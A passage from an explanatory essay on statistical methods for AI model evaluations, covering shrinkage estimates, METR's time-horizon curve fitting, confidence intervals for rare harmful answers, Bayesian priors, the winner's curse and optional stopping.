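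Pooling increased the error on one set of text-generation tasks from the benchmark BIG-bench, where the direct estimate had a mean squared error of 0.0010, compared with 0.0016 for empirical Bayes and 0.0195 for the regression. Most topics in BIG-bench have many questions, so the direct estimates were already precise. The advantage of empirical Bayes was only slightly smaller when Fogliato and colleagues analysed each model separately, so a tester running a one-off evaluation can shrink the results on different topics toward each other even if she has no data on earlier models.

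Their intervals were also about 20% narrower than the direct ones, but *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) warns that naive pooling across tasks makes the intervals for individual tasks invalid.

Fogliato and colleagues left open how to choose between a direct and a shrunken estimate when the truth is unknown. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) offer a method in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They first use easily collected predictions, such as grades from an AI judge, to make each direct estimate more precise, and then shrink the results. They also derive a cross-validation score that uses the sampled data to estimate the total error of both direct and shrunken estimators, so a tester can compare them. They tried this on two datasets for which they knew every outcome, a benchmark with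 automatic grading and a set of conversations that people had graded. Shrinking reduced the error in both. The method requires the tester to sample questions at random with known probabilities.

Pooling is especially useful where no unbiased estimator exists, as with pass@k when there are fewer than k attempts. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) used five attempts per task to estimate the chance that 60 attempts would all succeed and the average of pass@1 to pass@60. They calculated both from a single distribution of success probabilities fitted to all tasks. On 3,600 graduate-level science questions, the pooled estimates had an average error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for a plug-in estimate that treated each task separately. On sets of 30 to 53 mathematics problems, the errors were 6.6 and 14.8 points. But when there were at least as many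 attempts as the quantity required, the unbiased formula was more accurate than the pooled estimate in every comparison.

### The slope of METR's curve

METR's time horizon method, for example, shrank slopes toward the wrong value until 3 March 2026. Its fitting procedure subtracted a penalty of β², the square of the curve's slope, from the measure of fit, which pulled every slope toward zero. A slope of zero would mean that an AI does equally well on tasks of every length, which nobody expects. Alexander Barry, who analysed the problem for METR, calls the penalty a mistake.

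The penalty flattened the fitted curve, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. In a hypothetical case, suppose an AI succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and the suite has few longer ones. If its log-odds of success fall by 1 with each doubling of task length, its 50% horizon is 2.6 hours. If the penalty flattens the slope to 0.7, the estimated horizon rises to 3.9 hours. For a weak AI that succeeds on 20% of one-hour tasks, the same flattening lowers the estimate from 23 minutes to 15. The real effect was smaller, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20% when METR removed the penalty.

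Barry then tried shrinking the slopes toward their average over all AIs, which is a more plausible centre. Predictions kept improving as he shrank the slopes further, so he gave all the AIs the same slope. He tested this by removing one family of similar tasks at a time from an AI's data, fitting the curve to the remaining tasks and predicting the AI's success on the removed family. The shared slope predicted best of all the curves he tried, by both squared error and likelihood. Giving each AI its own slope apparently increased variance more than it reduced bias.

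The choice of slope matters a lot for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon in METR's data at the time, at 11 hours 59 minutes with its own slope. Barry's figures imply about 8 hours 20 minutes with the shared slope, which is 30% less from the same runs. His test does not show which figure is more accurate for Opus 4.6, because it averages over many AIs, most of them weaker, and the suite has few tasks long enough to show where Opus 4.6 starts to fail. Errors in the task lengths and other choices of curve also affect the figure.

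Nguyen and Fithian took the shared slope as their baseline and made the rest of the curve more flexible. For AI number j, their simpler model is

log( p(t) / (1 − p(t)) ) = αⱼ − β·f(log₂ t),

where f is a smooth curve, called a spline, that never decreases and is the same for all 26 AIs. In METR's earlier tests, splines fitted to each AI separately had not beaten the baseline. A shared spline uses the data from every AI to find out how difficulty rises with task length. Their second model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and allows for similarities between tasks in a family and between runs on one task.

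They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They judged the predictions by 12 measures, combining four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Two of the rules assess the 50% and 80% horizons themselves. Both new models beat the shared-slope baseline on all 12 measures, and the baseline beat METR's separate slopes on 11. The measures all use the same runs, so they are far from independent.

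Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, for which some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For most AIs, the uncertainty was too large to tell which statistical model predicted better, and for the strongest AIs the baseline and the two new models gave nearly the same curve. The spline therefore improves estimates for older AIs more than for a new frontier AI, where sharing the slope makes a much larger difference than the spline does.

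### When the new model is an outlier

The main objection to shrinkage is that a frontier model may really be different from its predecessors. Developers spend heavily to make each model better than the last, so a new model is not a random draw from the same group as the earlier ones. If it passes 14 of 20 tasks because its abilities have jumped, an estimate of 60% leaves out half of the observed jump just when the developer most needs to know about it.

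A tester can shrink toward the value that a trend predicts for the new model instead of toward the average of the old ones, and Kawano and colleagues' method allows for this. METR did something similar informally when it based its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol partly on the long-term trend. But a trend doesn't help with a model that departs from it. Kawano and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues of methods that use earlier models' results to predict a new model's full benchmark score from a few questions. When the new model was more accurate than the earlier ones, none of the methods consistently beat the plain average of a random subset of questions. These methods are more elaborate than simple shrinkage, but they also depend on the new model resembling the old ones, and they lose their advantage when the new model is better, which is the case that matters most for frontier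 evaluations.

Efron and Morris proposed a compromise, which they call limited translation: shrink as usual, but never move an estimate by more than a fixed number of standard errors. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, treat it as protection for individuals, for whom empirical Bayes can "fail spectacularly" even when it does well on average. If x is the measured distance from the centre in standard errors, r is A/D and c is the cap, the estimated distance is

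x·r/(r + 1) if |x| ≤ c·(r + 1), and x − c·sign(x) otherwise.

Efron and Morris used a cap of 0.68 standard errors for the baseball players. With the same cap, the estimate for the model that passed 14 of 20 tasks would be 63% instead of 60%. For a model that passed 18 of 20, ordinary shrinkage would reduce the estimate from 90% to 78%, and capped shrinkage only to 85%.

In the baseball example, the cap lowered the largest possible mean squared error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the raw average, and kept 80% of the expected reduction in total error. Clemente's estimate became .351, close to the .346 he went on to hit. But the total squared error on the actual data rose from 5.0 to 5.8, and the worst estimate, Thurman Munson's, got worse. Munson had started the season at .178 and hit .316 over the rest of it. Full shrinkage had raised his estimate to .244, while the capped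 rule raised it only to .218.

Clemente's start mostly reflected his ability and Munson's was mostly bad luck, but the cap treats both as possible outliers. Efron and Morris expected the cap to help Clemente because they knew from other seasons that he was an exceptional hitter. A tester would need similar outside evidence about a new model, such as its results on other benchmarks, to judge whether 14 out of 20 is a real jump or luck. More tasks would also help. If the model passed 140 of 200, ordinary shrinkage would only move the estimate from 70% to 68%, and capping it would hardly matter.

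## What a confidence interval says about one evaluation

An estimate such as 0% or 63% gives a developer no idea how far from the truth it might be, so testers usually add a range. The most common kind is the *confidence interval*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman developed in the 1930s. The tester fixes a rule in advance that turns the data X into a lower limit L(X) and an upper limit U(X). It is a 95% confidence procedure if

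P_θ( L(X) ≤ θ ≤ U(X) ) ≥ 0.95 for every possible θ.

The probability on the left is the procedure's *coverage*, the share of imagined repetitions in which the range contains the true value, θ. θ stays the same in every repetition, but the limits of the range vary.

The 95% therefore describes the rule for computing the limits. Once the tester has her data, the limits are two fixed numbers, and θ either lies between them or doesn't. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) quotes Neyman on whether a particular interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. His answer was "obviously in the negative". He wanted scientists to act as if the true value were inside the interval, but he denied that this involved any belief about whether it was.

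Coverage alone is a weak requirement. Morey and colleagues describe a procedure that takes two observations and reports the whole number line if the first is larger, and an empty range otherwise. This procedure has 50% coverage but is useless. Neyman's theory therefore has a second criterion. Among procedures with equal coverage, the better one excludes false values more often.

Many people still think a single 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found misunderstandings of intervals in every population studied, including people with long experience. Miller and Ulrich suggested that respondents in one such survey may have had a correct reading in mind. In *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) reply that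 the survey data do not support this, and that the correct reading only restates the definition of a confidence interval and implies nothing about where the true value is.

Coverage makes sense even for an evaluation that nobody will repeat, because, as Neyman pointed out in 1937, the problems need not be the same. If a statistician uses a valid 95% procedure on each of a thousand different problems, each with its own unknown quantity and kind of data, about 95% of her intervals will contain the true values. An institute that tests one model's hacking skills in March and another model's chemistry answers in June can count both intervals toward the same 95%.

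This removes the need to repeat any single evaluation, but the institute cannot check how often its intervals contained θ, because it never learns θ. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain, by contrast, soon learns whether it rained. After release, a developer could count harmful answers in a million real conversations, but this would measure a different estimand, because users' prompts will differ from the tester's written distribution. The institute therefore has to trust the mathematics, which holds only if the prompts are independent random draws and the grading is correct. Testing the procedure on artificial data with a known θ would reveal a bad formula, but not whether a real evaluation breaks these assumptions.

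### Intervals for no harmful answers in 300 trials

The textbook interval for a proportion treats the estimate as normally distributed. If θ̂ is the observed share of harmful answers in N trials, the 95% interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 · √( θ̂(1 − θ̂)/N ).

With no harmful answers, θ̂ is zero, so the square root is too, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The percentile bootstrap has the same problem. It draws 300 answers with replacement from the 300 observed ones, calculates the share that are harmful, repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the results. If all 300 observed answers are harmless, every resample gives a share of zero, so this interval also runs from 0% to 0%.

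If the true rate of harmful answers is 0.1%, 74% of evaluations would have no harmful answers, and the normal interval from each of these would miss the true rate. The interval's coverage is therefore about 26% instead of 95%.

The *Clopper-Pearson* interval avoids the approximation. It goes through the possible values of θ and rejects those that would make the observed result too improbable. Suppose the tester only wants an upper bound. At θ = 0.5%, the chance of no harmful answers is 0.995³⁰⁰, or 22%, so she keeps this value. At θ = 1% the chance is 4.9%, which is below 5%, so she rejects it. The boundary is the solution of

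(1 − θ)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which is θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

This is the one-sided exact 95% upper bound. The *rule of three* approximates it. Taking logarithms gives 300·ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so the bound is about 3/300, or 1%. In general, if no trial had a harmful result, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

For a two-sided 95% interval, the tester allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. If she sees x harmful answers, the upper limit is the θ at which x or fewer would occur with probability 2.5%, and the lower limit is the θ at which x or more would occur with that probability. When x is zero, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 1.22%. A developer who only worries about underestimating harm can use the one-sided bound, but the tester should choose between the one-sided bound and the two-sided interval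 before she sees the data.

Clopper-Pearson coverage is at least 95% and often higher. The lowest upper bound the one-sided rule can give in 300 trials is 0.99%, so it has 100% coverage for any model with a true rate below that and errs only for models with higher rates. Morey and colleagues quote an early critic, Bowley, who observed that a user of Neyman's method knows only that either the true value is within the limits or an improbable event has occurred.

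The *Wilson* interval keeps the normal approximation but uses it differently. The textbook interval calculates the spread from the estimate, which is why it collapses at zero. Wilson's method calculates the spread that each candidate θ would produce, and keeps θ if

(θ̂ − θ)² ≤ z² · θ(1 − θ)/N, where z = 1.96.

With θ̂ = 0, dividing both sides by θ gives θ ≤ z²(1 − θ)/N, so the upper limit is z²/(N + z²) = 3.84/303.84, or 1.26%. For other results, the tester solves a quadratic equation. The midpoint of the interval is (x + z²/2)/(N + z²). *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) explains this as the success rate after adding about four invented trials, half of them successes.

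The methods compare as follows for no harmful answers and for three:

| Two-sided 95% interval | 0 of 300 | 3 of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.13% to 2.13% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 2.33% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 1.22% | 0.21% to 2.89% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.26% | 0.34% to 2.90% |

Anglin also proposes fixing the bootstrap by adding equal numbers of invented successes and failures before resampling. For 0 of 300, adding one of each gives an upper limit of 1.0%, and adding two of each gives 1.6%. This keeps the interval from collapsing to zero, but the tester has to choose how many answers to invent, and with so few harmful answers that choice noticeably changes the upper limit.

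The coverage of 95% Wilson intervals can fall well below 95% when harm is rare. After one harmful answer in 300 trials, the lower limit is 0.059%. If the true rate is 0.058%, every evaluation with at least one harmful answer gives an interval entirely above the true rate. This happens in 16% of evaluations, so coverage is 84%. These errors overstate the harm, which a cautious developer may accept, but the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound can understate it. With no harmful answers the bound is 0.89%, yet a model with a true rate of 0.9% would produce none in 6.6% of evaluations. Clopper-Pearson is safer for an upper bound on a rare harm.

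### How the methods perform on tests of language models

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought standard errors and normal intervals to a field that mostly reported bare scores. Miller, who worked at Anthropic, estimates what NIST calls generalized accuracy, and he points out that many tests draw their questions in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions wrong. His clustered standard error accounts for this:

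SE²(clustered) = SE²(simple) + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where n is the number of questions, s̄ is the average score and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j in the same group. If scores in a group tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

Using real results from Anthropic models, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points on DROP, compared with a simple one of 0.44. The ratio of clustered to simple error was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, and only 1.10 on a third test. Miller doesn't report coverage, but it can be estimated from these ratios. If the clustered figures are right, a nominal 95% interval based on the simple standard error would cover the true value about 48% of the time on DROP and 70% on MGSM.

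Exact methods do not solve this problem. Chandrahas (2026) notes in *evalci*, a software library for such comparisons, that Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals both assume independent items. If the tester's 300 prompts were ten variants each of 30 templates, and the model always treated variants of a template alike, she would have only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 9.5% instead of 0.99%. With no harmful answers, every score equals the average, so every term in the clustered formula is zero whether or not the prompts are grouped. She has to know about the grouping from how she wrote the prompts.

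Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals on simulated data (the CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation). They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. Wilson intervals and Bayesian credible intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every test size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. In a second simulation, with grouped questions, even Miller's clustered intervals contained the true accuracy less than 95% of the time when tests were small.

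These coverage figures are averages over many true accuracies, but the definition of coverage requires 95% at every one. Only about one in a thousand values from a uniform distribution lies below 0.1%, so average coverage could be 92.5% even if coverage were very poor for rare harms. The simulation also favoured the Bayesian intervals, because their prior was the same uniform distribution that produced the true accuracies, which guarantees the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions of accuracy and report that Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal intervals.

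Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, looked at worst cases as well as averages. He simulated tests of 15 to 100 items at twelve pass rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 repetitions. He also drew small samples from the results of large benchmarks and treated the average over the full benchmark as the true value. This is about as close as anyone can get to checking coverage on real model answers, but it only shows how well a sample represents that benchmark. He recommends Wilson intervals for pass rates and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, because they contained the true value less often than they should in nearly all conditions. For the difference between two models on the same pass/fail items, no bootstrap method reached 95% coverage even with 100 items.

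Arawjo's smallest and hardest case, with 15 items and a pass rate of 2%, has an expected 0.3 passes. This matches the 300-trial example, where a harm rate of 0.1% gives an expected 0.3 harmful answers. In both cases the normal interval contains the true rate about 26% of the time. The approximation's accuracy depends on the expected number of rare outcomes, so the number of trials alone can be misleading. Even with 3,000 trials, coverage at a harm rate of 0.1% is about 80%, because an evaluation with zero or one harmful answers gives an upper limit below the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues put "fewer than a few hundred datapoints" in their full title and deliberately set no fixed threshold, but for rare harms even a few thousand can be too few.

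### Coverage for the results that developers act on

A procedure can achieve its stated coverage overall and still be wrong much more often for a particular kind of result. Suppose an institute tests many models, of which 5% have a harm rate of 0.1% and 95% have a rate of 1.2%, and companies release only those that give no harmful answers in 300 trials. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound is wrong only when a model with the 1.2% rate gives no harmful answers, which has a probability of 2.7% for each such model. About 97.5% of the institute's bounds are therefore correct. But about 41% of the released models have a harm rate above their reported bound of 0.99%, because so few of the tested models have the lower rate.

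If the proportions were reversed, only about 0.2% of the released models would exceed the bound, even though the procedure, the data and the reported interval would be the same. A developer who wants to know how much to trust the bound for her model needs some idea of how common bad models are, which coverage does not provide.

A textbook example shows the same problem in a simpler form. An instrument gives two independent readings, and each is either θ + 1 or θ − 1 with equal chance. If the readings differ, their average is exactly θ. If they agree, θ is either one above or one below them, and the rule is to report the value one below. The readings differ half the time, and the rule is then always right. When they agree, it is right half the time, so its coverage is 75%. Yet neither result justifies 75% confidence in the answer, because the answer is certainly right if the readings differ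 and only 50% likely to be right if they agree.

Morey and colleagues give a richer example, in which rescuers have one attempt to reach a submersible's hatch. The submersible is 10 metres long, and the hatch is exactly in the middle, at an unknown position θ. Two bubbles rise from independent random points along its length. Both points must be within 5 metres of the hatch, so the farther apart the bubbles are, the narrower the range of possible hatch positions. If the bubbles are d metres apart, the hatch is within 5 − d/2 metres of their midpoint.

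Four statisticians propose intervals around the midpoint, all with 50% coverage:

- The first always extends 1.46 metres to each side, which follows from the sampling distribution of the midpoint.
- The second runs from one bubble to the other. The hatch is between them half the time.
- The third does the same, but cuts off impossible positions when the bubbles are more than 5 metres apart.
- The fourth takes the middle half of the possible positions.

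The bubbles then appear at 1 and 1.5 metres. Among repetitions with bubbles half a metre apart, the first interval contains the hatch 31% of the time, the second and third about 5% each, and the fourth 50%. If the bubbles had appeared at 0.5 and 9.5 metres, the first three "50%" intervals would certainly have contained the hatch.

The third procedure is the best by Neyman's criteria because it excludes every false position more often than the others do, but it is one of the worst for the rescuers. It gives the interval from 1 to 1.5 metres whether the bubbles are at −3.5 and 6 metres, in which case the hatch must be inside the interval, or at 1 and 1.5 metres, in which case it very probably isn't.

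Morey and colleagues know of only two general ways to avoid such contradictions: Neyman's refusal to attach probabilities to single intervals, and Bayesian inference. Defenders of conditional frequentist inference have a different reply, which goes back to R. A. Fisher. They consider only imagined repetitions that share a certain feature with the actual data. This feature, which Fisher called *ancillary*, shows how informative the data are but carries no information about θ itself. In the submersible example it is the distance d, which has the same distribution wherever the vessel lies. Among repetitions with the same d, the fourth interval has exactly 50% coverage, whatever d is. A Bayesian would give the same interval if all positions were equally likely beforehand, but the conditional argument needs no prior.

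David Cox gave a practical reason for conditioning in 1958. If a coin toss decides whether a scientist uses a precise instrument or a crude one, she should report the error of the instrument she actually used. The same situation can arise during an access window if a connection fails at random and a tester gets only 30 answers instead of 300, all of them harmless. She should report the upper bound for 30 trials, 9.5%, however likely the failure was. If the company had cut her off because of the answers, the number of trials would carry information about θ and would no longer be ancillary.

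The statistician George Casella also wanted frequentist methods to be valid after the data are in. Morey and colleagues quote his warning that "practitioners are going to make conditional (post-data) inferences". The conditional reply works well when there is a suitable feature to condition on. It does not help with the released models, because once the number of trials is fixed, the count of harmful answers contains all the information about θ, and no part of it is ancillary. If the tester conditions on the count itself, the bound of 0.99% is either right in every repetition or wrong in every repetition, depending on the unknown θ.

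### METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5

No exact formula gives a confidence interval for the time horizon, so METR uses the bootstrap. To simulate a new study, METR draws from the roughly 80 task families with replacement, so some appear more than once and others drop out. It then draws tasks within each chosen family and attempts within each chosen task. It recalculates the weights, which give tasks in larger families less influence, then refits the curve and reads off the horizon. The spread of the horizons over many simulated studies gives the interval.

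According to Alexander Barry's analysis for METR, task selection is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. Removing the roughly 15% of tasks that are public lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five tasks on which it had done unusually well. The bootstrap includes this kind of variation, but not errors in the task lengths or the choice of curve.

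Nobody knows the true horizons, so the coverage of these intervals is uncertain. Arawjo's results suggest that bootstrap intervals from about 80 families could be too narrow, though he studied averages, not fitted curves. Anglin simulated texts grouped by author and found that a hierarchical bootstrap gave intervals that were too wide when each author had written only a few texts. METR's intervals could similarly be too wide, since some families contain only one task. Someone could settle this by simulating AIs with known horizons on METR's tasks, as Bowyer and colleagues did for accuracy.

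The intervals are also a poor guide to differences between AIs. METR resamples separately for each AI, but all of them attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set of tasks would raise all the horizons together. Two AIs can therefore have heavily overlapping intervals even when one is clearly better. Miller recommends calculating the difference between two AIs' scores on each question and putting an interval around the average difference, which cancels out much of the shared variation.

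METR's first published estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, made before it enlarged its task suite, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval extends further above the estimate (a factor of 4.2) than below it (a factor of 2.7). METR said it did not think the upper limit reflected the model's actual abilities, but the suite had too few long tasks to rule out a horizon that long with confidence.

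The interval reaches so far because the fitted curve falls slowly. METR put the 80% horizon at only 27 minutes, yet on the same curve the model would still succeed on about 30% of tasks that take a person 20 hours. The 50% horizon would move up to 20 hours if that success rate were 50%, and the suite has too few tasks of this length to distinguish the two rates. In simulated studies that happen to leave out some of the long tasks the model failed, the curve falls even more slowly and crosses 50% at task lengths far beyond those the suite can test.

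METR added that it would be surprised if further investigation showed a horizon above 20 hours. It based this judgement on its experience of working with the model, the model's performance on specific tasks (including some outside the suite) and its scores on other benchmarks. The bootstrap only resamples successes and failures on the suite, so the judgement adds information about this particular model that the interval doesn't use. METR can publish a limit it doesn't believe without contradicting itself, because a confidence interval in Neyman's theory is not a statement of belief.

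But a reader who cuts off the top of the interval because of METR's judgement no longer has a 95% confidence interval. In the submersible example, the third statistician could cut off positions without losing coverage because the hatch could not possibly be there. METR only called a horizon above 20 hours surprising, so if some models do have such horizons, the shortened interval will miss them. METR also did not say how unlikely it considered such a horizon or whether a shorter one would surprise it, so a developer cannot tell whether it considered 15 hours plausible.

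## Bayesian estimates from one evaluation

METR's remark about horizons above 20 hours drew on knowledge of Claude Opus 4.5 that its interval could not use. Bayesian inference has a place for such knowledge. Before the test, the tester writes down a prior for the unknown quantity. Afterwards she multiplies the prior probability of each possible value by the probability that this value would have produced the data she saw, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. This gives the *posterior*:

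p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) · p(θ) / p(x).

The term p(x | θ), taken as a function of θ with the data held fixed, is the *likelihood*. Of all the results she might have seen, the calculation uses only the one she saw. The earlier figure of 41%, the share of released models with a harm rate above their bound, was a posterior probability, and its prior was the assumed mix of tested models.

### No harmful answers and four priors

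A convenient prior for a harm rate θ is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1)·(1 − θ)^(b−1). After x harmful answers in n trials, the posterior is also a beta distribution, with parameters a + x and b + n − x. The prior therefore has the same effect as adding a harmful and b harmless answers to the data, and the posterior mean is (a + x)/(a + b + n).

The uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally probable, has a = b = 1. With no harmful answers in 300 trials, the posterior mean is 1/302, or 0.33%, and θ has a 95% probability of being below 0.99%. The exact one-sided confidence bound is the same to two decimals, but the Bayesian bound is a claim about this particular model and holds only if one accepts the prior.

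Jeffreys' prior has a = b = ½. It comes from a rule that gives equivalent answers whether the tester works with the harm rate, its logarithm or its odds. A uniform prior lacks this property because a distribution that is flat for the rate is not flat for its logarithm.

The table adds two other priors. One has a = 1 and b = 499, which represent the 500 invented trials based on earlier models. The other is flat in the logarithm of θ, for θ between one in a million and 1.

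| Prior | Posterior mean | 95% upper bound | Probability that θ is below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33% | 0.99% | 26% |
| Jeffreys | 0.17% | 0.64% | 56% |
| Earlier models | 0.125% | 0.37% | 55% |
| Flat in log θ | 0.04% | 0.23% | 88% |

These answers differ so much because the data provide little information about low rates. A clean result in 300 trials is 15 times as probable at a harm rate of 0.1% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as probable at 0.01% as at 0.1%. Below about 0.1% the likelihood is almost flat, so the posterior there has nearly the same shape as the prior.

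If there had been 30 harmful answers, the uniform and Jeffreys priors would have given means of 10.3% and 10.1%, a difference few people would care about. With no harmful answers, adding trials shrinks the gap in percentage points, but the uniform prior's mean stays about twice as high as Jeffreys'. After 3,000 clean trials, the means are 0.033% and 0.017%.

The log-flat prior is even more fragile. Reducing its lower limit from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the posterior mean from 0.044% to 0.023%, although no test of this size could distinguish between rates that low. With no lower limit, the posterior probabilities cannot be made to add up to 1.

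All four priors give roughly the same answer to whether the rate is below 1%. Their answers to whether it is below 0.1% range from "probably not" to "very probably", because at that threshold the answer depends mostly on the prior.

### Two meanings of "unbiased"

An estimator can be right on average in two ways. Unbiasedness in the usual sense fixes the truth and averages over the estimates: E[δ(X) | θ] = θ for every θ. One can also fix the estimate and average over the truth:

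E[θ | δ(X) = d] = d for every d.

This means among all the cases in which the tester reports 10%, the true values average 10%. A reader of the report knows the estimate and wants to know the true value, so this second average is closer to what she needs. But it requires a probability distribution for θ, which the usual definition does not.

In the earlier example, the models' true pass rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the test's error is about the same size. The raw pass rate is unbiased in the usual sense, since it averages 70% for models whose true rate is 70%. But models that score 70% have true rates averaging only about 60%, because a high score usually reflects both ability and luck. The shrunken estimate of 60% is therefore right on average for models that scored 70%, even though shrunken estimates average 10 points too low for models whose true rate is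 70%.

If the prior is right, then across all cases where the posterior mean is d, the true value averages d. A posterior mean is by definition the average true value given the data. If several data sets lead to the same posterior mean d, the true value averages d for each of them, and so for all of them together.

No estimator can be unbiased in both ways unless it makes no errors at all. To see this, work out the average of the product δ·θ over models and data. If the estimator is unbiased given the truth, the average is E[θ²]. If it is unbiased given the estimate, the average is E[δ²]. With both properties, the mean squared error is

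E[(δ − θ)²] = E[δ²] − 2E[δθ] + E[θ²] = 0,

so the estimate always equals the truth. A real test has errors, so a tester with the correct prior who reports posterior means must be biased in the usual sense.

The uniform prior's 0.33% would be the average harm rate of models with a clean record if the prior were right, meaning that harm rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. In such a population, half of all models would answer more than half of these prompts harmfully. Nobody believes this about frontier models, so 0.33% can't be taken as the average harm rate of frontier models with a clean record, which is what the developer cares about.

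### The best of several scores

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model with 300 prompts each and chooses the one with the fewest harmful answers. She doesn't know that all ten give harmful answers to 1% of prompts. About 40% of the time, at least one version gives no harmful answers in the test, and the chosen version's observed rate averages 0.24%. Each of the ten estimates is unbiased in the usual sense, but the estimate for the version she chooses is on average about four times too low.

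*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for decisions in general. In its simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed, in a correction to their simulations, that this overestimate is smaller when the true values lie further apart, since the best option then more often has the highest estimate.

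Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that choosing the option with the best estimate need not be a bad decision. The mistake is to accept that estimate without adjusting it. In the example, all the versions are equally harmful, so the developer loses nothing by choosing the one with the best estimate, but she may release it because she thinks its rate is 0.24%.

The same thing happens when a tester tries several scaffolds and reports the highest score as the model's capability, or when a company quotes the benchmark its model did best on. A reader of a one-off evaluation often cannot tell how many other scores there were.

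Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian estimates as a remedy. If the prior is right, the winner's posterior mean needs no further correction, because the posterior already accounts for the data the tester used to choose the winner. But a convenient prior may not be enough. With a separate uniform prior for each of the ten versions, the winner's posterior mean averages 0.57%, still well below 1%. The developer needs a prior that reflects how similar a model's versions usually are to one another.

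Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, who work on online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that Bayesian analysis is "arguably especially susceptible under selection" to the choice of prior. The best correction also depends on the goal, according to *Valuing Winners* (2026). For instance, estimating the value of the chosen option is a different problem from limiting the loss from having missed a better one.

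A reader should discount a surprising score even if nobody selected it, and should discount it more when the test is noisier. For the models above, a score 20 points over the average implied an expected lead of about 10 points. If the test's error were 30 points instead of 10, the expected lead would be 2 points.

If the reader doesn't know which kind of test produced a score, a higher score can imply a smaller expected lead. Suppose both kinds are equally common and all the distributions are normal. The expected lead is then 6.0 points for a score 20 points above average, but only 5.3 for a score 40 points above, because such a high score almost certainly came from the noisy test. These discounts assume that true scores are about as spread out as the errors. If a few models are far better than the rest, a very high score is much more believable, which is the outlier objection to shrinkage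 again.

### When the tester decides to stop

Suppose a tester sends prompts until she gets a harmful answer, which happens on trial 300. If θ is the probability of a harmful answer on each trial, the probability of this result is (1 − θ)²⁹⁹·θ. Another tester plans exactly 300 trials and also gets one harmful answer. The probability of her result is 300·(1 − θ)²⁹⁹·θ, since the harmful answer could have come on any of the 300 trials. The two likelihoods differ only by the factor 300, which cancels when the posterior is normalized. With a uniform prior, both testers get a posterior mean of 0.66% for θ and a 95% upper bound of 1.57%.

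This agrees with the likelihood principle, under which two results support the same conclusions about θ if their likelihoods differ only by a constant factor. Confidence bounds violate the principle, as do unbiased estimates. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is 1.57% for the tester who planned 300 trials and 1.00% for the one who planned to stop at the first harmful answer.

Some Bayesian methods also violate the principle. Jeffreys' rule, for example, derives the prior from the sampling plan. It gives a = b = ½ for a fixed number of trials, but a = 0 and b = ½ for a tester who stops at the first harmful answer. The posterior means are then 0.50% and 0.33%, although the likelihoods are proportional.

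Critics of the principle worry that a tester could get the result she wants by choosing when to stop. Suppose a company wants a 95% upper bound below 1% on the rate of harmful answers. It can stop after 300 trials if there were no harmful answers, after 473 if there was only one, or after 628 if there were only two. If the number of trials had been fixed in advance, each of these results would give an exact bound just below 1%. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% passes 4.9% of the time if the company checks only at 300 trials, 7.5% if it can also check at 473, and 9.3% if it can check at all three points. With two or three checks, the bound therefore has less than its nominal 95% coverage.

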